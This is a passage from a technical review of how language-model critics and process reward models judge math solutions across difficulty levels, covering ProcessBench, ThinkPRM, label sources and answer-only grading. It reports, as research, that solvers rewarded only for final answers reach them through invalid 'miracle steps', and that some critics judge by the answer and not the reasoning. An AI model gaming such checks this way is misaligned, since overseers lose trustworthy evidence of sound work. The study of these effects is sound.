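A high score means an easy problem. Each of the fifteen models then acted as a critic and judged up to eight solutions per problem from every solver, half of them right and half wrong where possible. For each solution, the critic wrote an explanation and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

Zhou and colleagues prompted these critics without training them, so the results concern what makes solutions hard to judge and don't directly show whether training on easier problems carries over to harder ones. A solution counts as right if its final answer is right, and the critic doesn't have to locate the error in a wrong one. Besides the acceptance rate, the study measures a detection rate, the share of wrong solutions that the critic rejects for any reason.

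When Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, the acceptance rate fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, while the detection rate showed no consistent trend. The main difference on hard problems was that these critics rejected more correct solutions.

This is likely because critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one MATH problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same color. The bags match if he returns either of those two, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right. GPT-4o, acting as critic, also counted six balls and two matching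 ones, but gave 1/5 as the answer and rejected the solution.

Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 correct solutions from each difficulty group and examined GPT-4o's critiques of them. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each critique included an attempt at the problem and whether that attempt contained a mistake. Among the critiques that wrongly rejected a solution, the share with a mistaken attempt grew with difficulty and reached 39.1% on hard problems.

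GPT-4.1-mini found no solving mistake in the remaining 61% or so of those rejections. Some of them may be correct, because right answers to hard problems more often rest on a false step. This study counts rejecting such a solution as an error because the final answer matches the key. Part of the measured fall in acceptance may therefore come from this labeling.

Results outside mathematics support the idea that critics solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On the hardest multiple-choice logic questions, the critics did worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the critic always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right solution. It also accepts about half of the wrong solutions, because they picked the same wrong option. It therefore accepts 0% of right solutions and detects about 50% of wrong ones, for an average of 25%, where guessing would get 50%. Mathematics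 problems have too many possible answers for wrong answers to match this often.

**Solver strength.** To compare solvers on the same problems, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that every solver had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong solution from each solver. As a critic, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger solver. Nearly all the other critics showed the same pattern. Acceptance rates for correct solutions changed much less, from mostly above 70% for weak solvers to nearly 100% for strong ones.

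Weak solvers make errors that a critic can catch without solving the problem. One problem asks for the probability that two numbers, each drawn at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum. It then contradicted itself by counting that case as even, and concluded that the probability is 1, when the answer is 13/18. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing answers, and it found fewer of them in solutions from stronger solvers. When a strong solver is wrong, it is more likely to have overlooked a case early on and reasoned consistently from there.

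Faulty answer keys could exaggerate this result. If the key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong, and a critic that accepts the solution appears to have missed an error. Choosing problems that every solver got wrong at least once makes such cases more common, and strong solvers are the most likely to answer correctly when the key is wrong. Zhou and colleagues used several methods to check whether an answer matched the key, but these can't detect a wrong key. Wrong keys may explain some of the 51-point fall, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

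**The critic's own ability.** Across all problems, models that solved more were also better critics, and the relation was close to a straight line. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy here as the average of the acceptance and detection rates. Within narrow bands of difficulty, the relation changes:

- On hard problems (scores of 0.2 to 0.3), Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both were about 70% accurate as critics.
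- On medium problems (0.4 to 0.5), better solvers were steadily better critics. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and was 75% accurate, compared with 70% for a model that solved about half.
- On the easiest problems (0.9 and above), Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their accuracy as critics differed by about 10 points.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that no model in the study solved hard problems well enough for that ability to help it as a critic. On easy problems, solving ability does not distinguish the models, and accuracy depends on whether a critic can detect a subtle mistake in a solution it did not write.

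The main trends held for a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and for two other prompts, one of which told the critic to solve the problem first. When Zhou and colleagues turned on long reasoning in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, harder problems lowered detection as well as acceptance. Detection still fell as solvers got stronger, but less steeply. Most recent trained critics also write out long reasoning, so the finding that difficulty affects only the acceptance rate probably doesn't apply to them.

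These effects show up when a critic filters a solver's attempts. On fairly easy problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the accuracy gap between a 9-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma solver from 10.3 points to 2.5, because the smaller solver's errors were easier to remove. With strong solvers, or on the hardest problems, using GPT-4o instead of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B made little difference, and neither critic raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

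### Rejecting a solution and naming the wrong step

On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on PRM800K lost most of its olympiad score on flawed solutions, while Zhou and colleagues' critics lost accuracy on correct solutions as problems got harder. Both results can be right, partly because ProcessBench credits a critic for rejecting a flawed solution only if it also identifies the first wrong step.

Suppose a critic rejects 60% of flawed solutions at every difficulty. Among the solutions it rejects, it correctly locates the first error in 80% of those to school problems but only 50% of those to olympiad problems. Its detection rate doesn't change with difficulty, as in Zhou and colleagues' results for ordinary models, but its error-location accuracy on ProcessBench falls from 48% to 30%. Olympiad solutions have more steps, and it is less certain which one contains the first error.

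The mix of solvers also lowers critics' accuracy on olympiad problems. Stronger solvers wrote a larger share of the olympiad solutions, and Zhou and colleagues' critics missed those solvers' errors most often. ProcessBench also counts a solution as flawed if it reaches the right answer through a false step, which adds cases where the critic can't detect the error from the final answer.

One reasoning model's scores on two versions of the task suggest how much having to name the exact wrong step lowers F1. Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in the usual way and measured an F1 of 59.6 on Omni-MATH. *Process Reward Models That Think* reports 67.8 for the same model and subset when the prompt asks only for a yes or no on the whole solution, and 76.6 when the prompt has it look for the first wrong step before answering. Both higher scores appear to be based only on the final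 yes or no. The paper puts random guessing at 32.7 on this subset, but picking one of nine steps at random could score only about 13 under ProcessBench's rules.

The yes-or-no scores therefore can't be compared with ordinary ProcessBench results. The 76.6 is not evidence that this model locates errors better than QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 61.3 when it had to identify the exact step. The 8-to-17-point difference between the two tests of the 14-billion-parameter model is also only a rough guide, because the two groups used different prompts and may have calculated F1 differently.

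Some critics on ProcessBench behave as Zhou and colleagues would predict. GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of sound GSM8K solutions but only 58.4% of sound OlympiadBench ones. Its accuracy at locating errors fell less, from 70.0% to 45.8%. Zhou and colleagues examined the solving mistakes of this same critic. The PRM trained on PRM800K doesn't write out its reasoning, so it can't work out a wrong answer in writing and compare the solution with it. This may be why it rejects comparatively few sound solutions.

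### How much length can explain

A longer solution gives a critic more chances to raise a false alarm. A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the critic passes every sound step with the same probability, independently of the others, then

chance of accepting a sound solution = (chance of passing one sound step)^(number of steps)

The PRM trained on PRM800K accepts 95.3% of error-free GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. That implies about a 99.1% chance of accepting each step. At that rate, it would accept about 92% of error-free OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. It accepts 87.3%, so the extra length would explain about 3 points of the 8-point drop.

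The same calculation for other critics on ProcessBench gives the middle column below.

| Critic | Accepted on GSM8K | Expected on OlympiadBench from length alone | Accepted on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 95.3 | 92.1 | 87.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 91.7 | 86.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 96.9 | 94.8 | 92.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 95.3 | 92.1 | 54.6 |
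| o1-mini, prompted | 97.9 | 96.4 | 95.6 |

Solution length could account for more than half of o1-mini's drop in accuracy, but that drop is very small. For QwQ-32B-Preview, length accounts for about 3 points of the 41-point drop. When a critic starts rejecting many correct solutions, the number of steps explains little of the change.

The calculation deliberately assumes that olympiad steps are no harder to pass than grade-school ones, so any remaining drop in accuracy must have a cause other than solution length. It also uses the average length instead of the full range of lengths, which makes little difference when the chance of passing a step is so high.

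The weakest assumption is that false alarms on different steps are independent. A critic that doesn't recognize a method may object to several steps that use it, but one objection is enough to reject the solution. *Process Reward Models That Think* reports a related pattern in which its critic was more likely to mark later steps wrong after marking one wrong. If false alarms cluster, extra steps add fewer rejections and length explains less than the table suggests.

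The PRM's 95.3% acceptance rate on GSM8K comes from only 193 sound solutions, nine of which it rejected. Given the usual margin of error on so few rejections, the acceptance rate expected on OlympiadBench if length were the only cause could be anywhere from about 86% to 96%. The observed 87.3% is inside that range, so length alone could explain this PRM's lower acceptance rate.

Solving the formula for the same PRM's false-alarm rate per step gives about 0.9% on GSM8K, 1.7% on MATH, 1.6% on OlympiadBench and 2.0% on Omni-MATH. The PRM's training problems all came from MATH, yet it wrongly flags correct steps about as often on MATH as on OlympiadBench. The rate rises between grade-school arithmetic and competition mathematics, but increases little on problems harder than those used in training.

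False alarms matter even less on flawed solutions. To get credit, the critic has to pass every step before the first error and flag the error. Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors come early, in steps 0 to 3 on GSM8K and MATH and steps 1 to 5 on the olympiad subsets, so a typical olympiad solution has perhaps two more sound steps before its first error than a GSM8K or MATH solution. If the PRM passes each sound step 99.1% of the time, two more steps would lower its error-location accuracy from 53.1% to about 52%, but its accuracy on OlympiadBench is 35.7%.

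Length could still lower accuracy in ways this estimate leaves out. A critic may lose track of a definition from several steps back, or miss a contradiction between an early step and a late one. Zhang and colleagues' critics handled longer word lists than those they were trained on, but each comparison involved only two neighboring words. A direct test on mathematics would keep the problem and solver fixed and lengthen the solutions by adding valid steps.

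### Whether solving ability limits judging

Developers often use the strongest available model as a critic, assuming that models better at solving problems are also better at judging solutions. On a strict version of this view, a critic can't reliably judge solutions to problems it couldn't solve, and training on school problems helps only to the extent that the underlying model already understands olympiad mathematics.

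Prompted models on ProcessBench give this view some support. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Instruct scores 27.4 with 7 billion parameters, 41.3 with 14 billion and 52.2 with 72 billion, although the 32-billion version scores only 38.3. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini is the best critic there, at 82.4, and was also the best Omni-MATH solver in Gao and colleagues' tests. The overall correlation in Zhou and colleagues' results is also consistent with this view.

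Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is the clearest exception. It solves a third of Omni-MATH, but as a prompted critic it scores only 12.7 there because it approves almost everything, accepting 88% of the correct solutions and locating 6.9% of the errors. Training on MATH solutions from PRM800K was enough to raise its score to 44.3, so the model very likely already contained much of the olympiad mathematics it needed and had to be trained to use it for checking.

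The pattern is similar among larger models. The math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scores 31.7 on Omni-MATH, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 52.2, so making a model better at mathematics evidently doesn't make it a better critic.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) suggests that training a model to solve problems can make it worse at checking reasoning. The study compared nine versions of one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One had only imitation training, five also had reinforcement learning in a single field (mathematics, coding, science, following instructions or using tools), and three combined all five fields in different ways. Each version judged its own solutions, either from the final answer alone or from the full reasoning. Averaged over four fields, versions that solved more problems were better at judging from the answer alone (correlation 0.63) but worse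 at judging from the full reasoning (correlation −0.53).

The average hides what happened in mathematics. The table shows four of the versions on the 2024 AIME.

| Version | Problems solved | Judging from the answer alone | Judging from full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.0 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 77.7 | 81.2 | 93.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on tool use | 57.6 | 76.7 | 95.3 |
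| Reinforcement learning on all five fields together | 81.2 | 86.7 | 86.2 |

Training on mathematics improved both solving and checking. Across the nine versions, the correlation between solving AIME problems and judging the full reasoning is close to zero. The negative average is largely due to the version trained on all five fields together, which became very poor at judging whether its own responses followed instructions. Without that version, the correlation weakens to roughly −0.35, which is weak evidence with only eight points.

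The version in the last row is still a counterexample, since it scored 25 points higher at solving than the starting version but was worse at checking its own reasoning. The version trained on tool use barely improved at solving but became the best checker, which *To Mix or To Merge* attributes to practice in reacting to intermediate results. Each version judged only its own solutions, and some versions' solutions may have been easier to judge. The experiment is evidence against the idea that checking automatically keeps pace with solving, but it gives no reason to expect mathematics training to harm a critic.

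Zhou and colleagues' figures allow another check on the strict view. Imagine a critic that does nothing except solve the problem once and accept any solution with the same final answer. It accepts a right solution whenever its own attempt succeeds, and it rejects wrong ones as long as two wrong answers never coincide. Its accuracy would be

accuracy = (share of problems it solves + 1) / 2

A critic can judge a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing final answers. On the hard problems, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%, so this method would give 70% accuracy, which is about what the model achieved. Qwen3-32B solved about 60%, so the method would give 80%, but the model was only about 70% accurate. On the medium problems, the method would give Qwen3-32B 90%, but it got about 75%. The method's true figures would be lower because two models sometimes make the same mistake, but Qwen3-32B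 still seems to have judged less well than its solving ability allowed. The method also works only where there is a short final answer, and it can't show where a proof goes wrong.

### Longer critiques and repeated votes

A critic that isn't using its full ability should improve with more time on each solution or a little training in how to check. *Process Reward Models That Think* tests both with reasoning models. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote critiques of PRM800K solutions, and the team kept 1,000 that were not overlong and in which every step verdict matched the human label. They then trained several models, called ThinkPRM, to imitate these critiques. The solutions in the training data are all to MATH problems and contain about 8,000 labeled steps, roughly 1% of those in PRM800K.

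The table gives F1 for yes-or-no verdicts before and after this training, with the share of critiques that gave no usable verdict in brackets.

| Starting model | OlympiadBench before | OlympiadBench after | Omni-MATH before | Omni-MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 (51%) | 76.3 (1%) | 5.4 (55%) | 75.7 (2%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 (18%) | 73.4 (1%) | 45.7 (21%) | 74.0 (1%) |
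| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 (13%) | 87.3 (2%) | 67.8 (19%) | 85.7 (2%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (8%) | 73.1 (15%) | 55.5 (11%) | 73.2 (8%) |

Many of the untrained models' failures had little to do with mathematics. In some critiques, the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. In others, it stopped checking the solution and tried to solve the problem from scratch. Critiques with a correct verdict were mostly under 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while wrong ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000, close to the limit.

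Most of the 14-billion-parameter model's gain may come from finishing its critiques properly. Its F1 on Omni-MATH rose 18 points, but if unusable critiques count as errors and lower F1 in proportion, its score on the critiques it finished would have risen only from about 83 to 88. Prompt wording also matters, since asking the untrained model to look for the first wrong step raises its score to 76.6, halfway to the trained score. Unusable critiques can't be the main reason for the smallest model's low score, because it finished about half of its critiques and still scored far below random guessing.

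The study also compares ThinkPRM, by problem difficulty, with a PRM that starts from the same model and was trained on all of PRM800K, but gives scores without reasons. Both chose among a solver's attempts at 100 MATH problems and 86 graduate-level physics questions. ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly at MATH levels 3 to 5 and on the harder physics questions. The difficulty of the training data can't explain this, since both critics were trained on solutions to the same set of problems. The advantage probably comes from writing out the check, although each level contains only a few dozen questions at most.

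The team then made the critics reason for longer by adding a phrase such as "Let's verify again" at the end of a critique and letting the model continue, for up to four rounds. On 200 Omni-MATH solutions from ProcessBench, ThinkPRM kept improving with more tokens and finished 15 F1 points ahead of the PRM that gives no reasons. The same model without critic training got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning thus recovers some of the accuracy lost on olympiad problems, but apparently only if the critic has learned to use the extra tokens.

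The other way to use more computing is to generate several independent critiques. Averaging four of them helped ThinkPRM choose better solutions to MATH problems, but averaging eight was hardly better. For the same number of tokens, separate critiques did about as well as one long critique with rechecks, and sometimes slightly better.

Zheng and colleagues' results show how far a vote over eight critiques helps with the gap between easy and hard problems.

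| Prompted critic | GSM8K, one critique | GSM8K, eight | Omni-MATH, one critique | Omni-MATH, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47.3 | 36.5 | 32.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 75.6 | 76.2 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 62.2 | 65.8 | 30.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 66.1 | 74.9 | 33.6 | 41.0 |

Voting raised the three large models' scores by 1 to 9 points, but the gap between the two subsets stayed about the same, at 24 to 34 points. It lowered the smallest model's score. Voting removes errors that vary from one critique to the next, but if a critic makes the same mistake about a step every time, all eight critiques will give the same wrong verdict.

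QwQ-32B-Preview gained far more from voting. On Omni-MATH, it located 29.5% of errors and accepted 41.9% of sound solutions with one critique, and 55.7% and 68.0% with eight. Both figures rose, whereas a critic that only became stricter or more lenient would have improved on one and lost on the other. This suggests that many of its single critiques ended without a usable verdict, the same failure that *Process Reward Models That Think* found in this model. Voting can make up for those critiques if enough of the others finish.

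## What a right final answer proves on easy and on hard problems

Outcome labels are easy to produce at any difficulty, as long as the problem has a short answer that can be checked against a key. Developers could therefore train critics directly on olympiad problems instead of relying on transfer from easier ones. But a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems than on easy ones.

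Zheng and colleagues measured this while building ProcessBench. They drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and kept the weakest and strongest solvers from dominating the sample. Annotators looked for errors in both the right-answer and wrong-answer solutions. The table covers those with right answers.

| Subset | Solutions with right answers | Containing a reasoning error | Share |
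|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share rose with difficulty for every solver, and no solver was much worse than the rest. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error, which might inflate the figures for hard problems. But in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let their annotators ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer, and still found that the share rose with difficulty.

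Experts also agreed less often on solutions to harder problems. The first three annotators were unanimous on 96% of the sound solutions for GSM8K, 92% for MATH, 85% for OlympiadBench and 80% for Omni-MATH. For flawed solutions, the figures were 67%, 59%, 53% and 48%.

Experts agree much less often on where an error is than on whether there is one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators marked 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same result, so they probably discarded more flawed solutions than sound ones. The true share for Omni-MATH may therefore be higher than 51.8%.

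The share of right answers that rest on faulty reasoning rises with difficulty partly because solvers produce fewer sound solutions to harder problems. Suppose a solver reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in 4 of every 100 attempts, however hard the problem is. If it also solves 90 properly, about 4% of its right answers are flawed. If it solves only 4 properly, half are flawed. The share therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the particular solver, and it should fall as solvers improve.

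### Newer solvers

ProcessBench's solvers all date from 2024. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 former olympiad contestants and national finalists grade proofs by newer models. On a set of 112 competition problems with final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by only 8% when the judges required a valid proof as well as a right answer, but o3's fell by almost 30%. The judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded, which implies that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time if their mistakes were independent.

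Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, picked 32 problems that a small model had got right only through flawed reasoning. On these, GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers, compared with 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. This selection makes the shares too high to serve as general rates.

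The most recent figures come from physics. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. The researchers didn't count an unproved but plausible claim as an error, so their standard was more lenient than ProcessBench's. The 16% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

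Right answers come with flawed reasoning much more often when the problems are harder and the grading is strict. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only 12.5% of o1's right answers and 14.3% of o3-mini's came with fully correct reasoning, and none of DeepSeek R1's did.

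Better solvers thus reduce the problem on any fixed set of questions, but developers also move on to harder ones. On the recent open-ended problems in *Hard2Verify*, annotators marked 42% of the steps by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as wrong.

### How flawed reasoning reaches a right answer

In an example from Mang and colleagues, the task is to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation for all positive whole numbers. The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The solver tries two pairs that fail, then tries the right one without deriving it. It checks the equation only for n = 1 and declares the pair a solution. While arguing that no other pair works, it makes a calculation error that happens not to matter. The answer check marks this work as correct.

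They sorted such cases by type. In the largest group, the solver used an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In other cases, the solver generalized from a few examples, made a convenient assumption that happened to be true, or got the right number by coincidence, such as by "simplifying" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

Another group of solutions jumps to the right result with no derivation. Mang and colleagues call this a miracle step and suspect that the model remembers the answer. When they made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. This fits memorization but doesn't prove it, since some answers may be easier to guess.

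On at least one kind of hard problem, few solutions fail because of miscalculations. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, averaged across models, 85% of solutions failed for logical gaps and 60% for generalizing from special cases, but only 7% for miscalculations. A critic that has mostly learned to catch miscalculations would therefore miss many of the flaws in solutions with right answers.

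### Clean easy labels or noisy hard ones

Take 100 solutions with right answers and 100 with wrong ones. A perfect critic, which rejects a solution exactly when it contains an error, rejects all 100 with wrong answers and some of the others. It disagrees with the outcome labels only on those others:

disagreement = (solutions with a right answer and a reasoning error) / 200

At GSM8K's rate, 3.5 out of 200 solutions, or about 2%, are labeled "right" despite being flawed. The share is 9% at MATH's rate, 16% at OlympiadBench's and 26% at Omni-MATH's. All the labeling errors are of this kind, so collecting more labels doesn't average them out. On Omni-MATH, the label "wrong" is reliable, but about half of the solutions labeled "right" are flawed.

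Answer keys can also be less accurate on hard questions. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems have errors that break them, while Yeadon and colleagues found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

The best argument for easy labels follows from these figures. A critic trained on grade-school problems has to judge unfamiliar mathematics, but nearly all the labels it learned from are correct. Training on olympiad problems makes the mathematics more familiar but adds false labels. Hase and colleagues found the same trade-off for solvers, where easy data could beat hard data if the hard labels contained more errors. DeepCritic's results also fit, since it performed better when trained with human labels on MATH than with answer-based labels on a mixture that included olympiad problems, though the human-labeled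 set was also larger.

Mang and colleagues show that a solver rewarded only for right answers can reach them through invalid reasoning. They rewarded one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for right final answers and another according to scores from a critic that follows a marking scheme for each problem. With 1,024 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, the copy rewarded for answers found the right answer at least once on 58% of problems, but did so with valid reasoning on only 27%. The copy trained with the critic reached 84% and 63%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, so some of the improvement may come from its help rather than the change of reward.

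But labels on easy problems are clean because answer and reasoning nearly always agree, which also leaves a critic little training signal for telling them apart. On GSM8K, a critic that ignored the steps and judged only whether the final answer was right would match every outcome label, while a perfect critic would match 98%. Outcome labels therefore never favor checking the steps. They rarely penalize it on easy problems, but do so in a quarter of cases on olympiad problems.

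From easy problems, an outcome-trained critic learns either to check the steps or to work out the answer itself, whichever is easier for it. Sun, Yu and colleagues suggested that recognizing sound steps is easier for a model than working out the answer. That may no longer be true of recent models on grade-school problems, because they can solve most of them.

Critics use the reference answer when they have it. Yeadon and colleagues prompted eight models to look for errors, with and without the reference answer, and warned them that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. When a flawed solution's final answer was wrong, having the reference answer raised the share of errors caught by 30 percentage points. When the final answer was right, the share of flawed solutions caught fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

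They then gave seven of the models a false reference answer. When it matched a solution's wrong answer, the models flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. When it contradicted a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 points more often, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning. These models weren't trained as critics for this experiment, but the results show that a model can easily seem to be checking an argument when it is only checking the answer.

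*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a similar weakness in trained critics. One PRM, trained on Math-Shepherd's answer-based labels for GSM8K and MATH, located about 21% of the errors in MATH solutions with wrong answers but only 10% in those with right answers. A PRM trained from the same model on PRM800K's human labels located 48% and 50%, respectively. The pattern isn't universal, since Math-Shepherd's original PRM did about equally badly on both kinds of Omni-MATH solution.

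### Why repeated completion doesn't fix the labels

Monte Carlo labels rate individual steps, but each completion still counts as a success or failure based on its final answer. A completion that reaches the right answer through a miracle step can therefore make the false step before the completion look good. Wang, Yang and colleagues warn that this lets flawed reasoning into data like Math-Shepherd's.

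Repeated completion can also mark sound steps as wrong. Under Math-Shepherd's rule, this happens when all N completions fail, so

chance of the label "wrong" = (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance that one completion reaches the right answer. If a model succeeds 70% of the time from a sound step, eight completions almost never all fail. If the problem is so hard that it succeeds only 5% of the time, they all fail 66% of the time, and the label condemns a sound step. A stronger model would give the same step a different label.

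*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, from Alibaba, compares labels by training several PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table shows their F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completion, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
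| Repeated completion, the team's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Judge model, the team's data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The two PRMs trained on the team's data differ only in their labels. The one labeled by repeated completion scored 13 points higher than the other as a critic of GSM8K solutions, but 16 points lower on Omni-MATH. We would expect this if final answers are good evidence about steps on easy problems but poor evidence on hard ones.

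The two PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels fail in different ways. On Omni-MATH, the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepts 95% of error-free solutions but locates only 4% of errors, so it approves almost everything. The one trained on the team's data accepts only 54% of error-free solutions and locates 12% of errors. Labels that mark sound steps as wrong on hard problems could explain the second result, but the team didn't test this.

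### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

To remedy this, the team combined two imperfect sources of labels. It had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge every step, and kept a solution only if the judge's location for the first error matched the one from the repeated completions. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this condition. A PRM trained on the kept solutions did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

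In a larger run, the filter cut 3 million solutions to 1.5 million. Training the PRM on hard labels rather than soft ones made little difference before filtering, but was clearly better afterwards.

The team also tried requiring more than one successful completion before counting a step as correct, and the PRM got worse as the required number rose. Epic50k and *GenPRM* use stricter rules with apparent success, but they compare the chance of success after a step with the chance before it or from the start. This may keep sound steps from being marked wrong in problems where success is always rare.

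The critic they released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, has F1 scores of 82.4 on GSM8K, 77.6 on MATH, 67.5 on OlympiadBench and 66.3 on Omni-MATH. Its lead over the PRM trained on PRM800K grows from 14 points on GSM8K to 22 on Omni-MATH. It also beats its own judge, a model ten times its size, on all four subsets. On MATH and Omni-MATH, it locates errors about equally often whether the final answer is right or wrong. On OlympiadBench, it still locates a smaller share of errors when the final answer is right, 48% compared with about 58% when the answer is wrong.

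This filter lets researchers use hard problems without trusting their answers completely, but it discards half the data or more. It isn't evidence of easy-to-hard transfer, because the team's starting set of about 500,000 questions was not limited to easy ones. The filter also needs a judge that can follow the solutions, and it keeps a false label when the judge and the completions make the same mistake.

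### Tests that mark critics by final answers

Evaluation has the same problem as training. If a test counts a critic as correct whenever its verdict matches the answer check, and half the solutions have right final answers, a perfect critic scores 98% when right-answer solutions contain errors as often as they do in GSM8K, but 74% at Omni-MATH's rate. A critic that just recognizes right answers scores 100% in both cases.

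Best-of-N selection can also favor the wrong critic. Suppose a solver writes two solutions to an olympiad problem. The first jumps to the right answer without justifying it, and the second is sound until an error near the end makes its answer wrong. A critic that checks steps rejects both and may rank the second higher, which counts as a failure. A critic that recognizes the right answer picks the first, which counts as a success.

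This may be why the ranking of PRMs by label source reversed between best-of-eight selection and ProcessBench. In selection, the PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.9%, the one trained on the judge's labels 65.3%, and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. These differences are small, and none of the three beat a simple majority vote, at 66.2%. The team also found that several published PRMs, including Skywork's and Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs' scores may depend more on the answer than on the reasoning.

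Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the gap between accuracy as measured by answer checks and by human checks persisted as they sampled more solutions.

Several results on transfer rely on answer checks. Sun, Yu and colleagues' voting results and the best-of-32 results in *Generative Verifiers* show that critics trained on easier problems help solvers reach right answers to harder ones, but some of those answers probably came with flawed reasoning. Answer checks can also make critics look worse than they are. At ProcessBench's rates, the share of right-answer solutions that a perfect critic accepts would fall from 96.5% on GSM8K to 48.2% on Omni-MATH, which may explain part of the drop in acceptance that Zhou and colleagues measured. The ProcessBench gains of DeepCritic and *GenPRM* don't have this problem, because people marked the errors.

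## What such critics can do for supervising harder problems

A critic that misses half the errors in olympiad solutions can still be useful, depending on what people do with its verdicts. It only has to rank solutions roughly to help pick the best of several attempts, but it must almost never pass a flawed proof if it is certifying proofs that no person will check. Filtering solutions, guiding revisions and rewarding a solver in training require a level of reliability between these two.

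### Ranking several attempts

To rank solutions well, a critic only has to score a sound solution highest, provided the solver has written one:

chance of at least one sound solution in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A solver with a 10% chance of solving a problem soundly on each attempt has an 81% chance of writing at least one sound solution in 16 independent attempts. A perfect critic would raise the solver's success rate from 10% to 81% by picking out a sound solution whenever there is one, and a mediocre critic could still improve it substantially.

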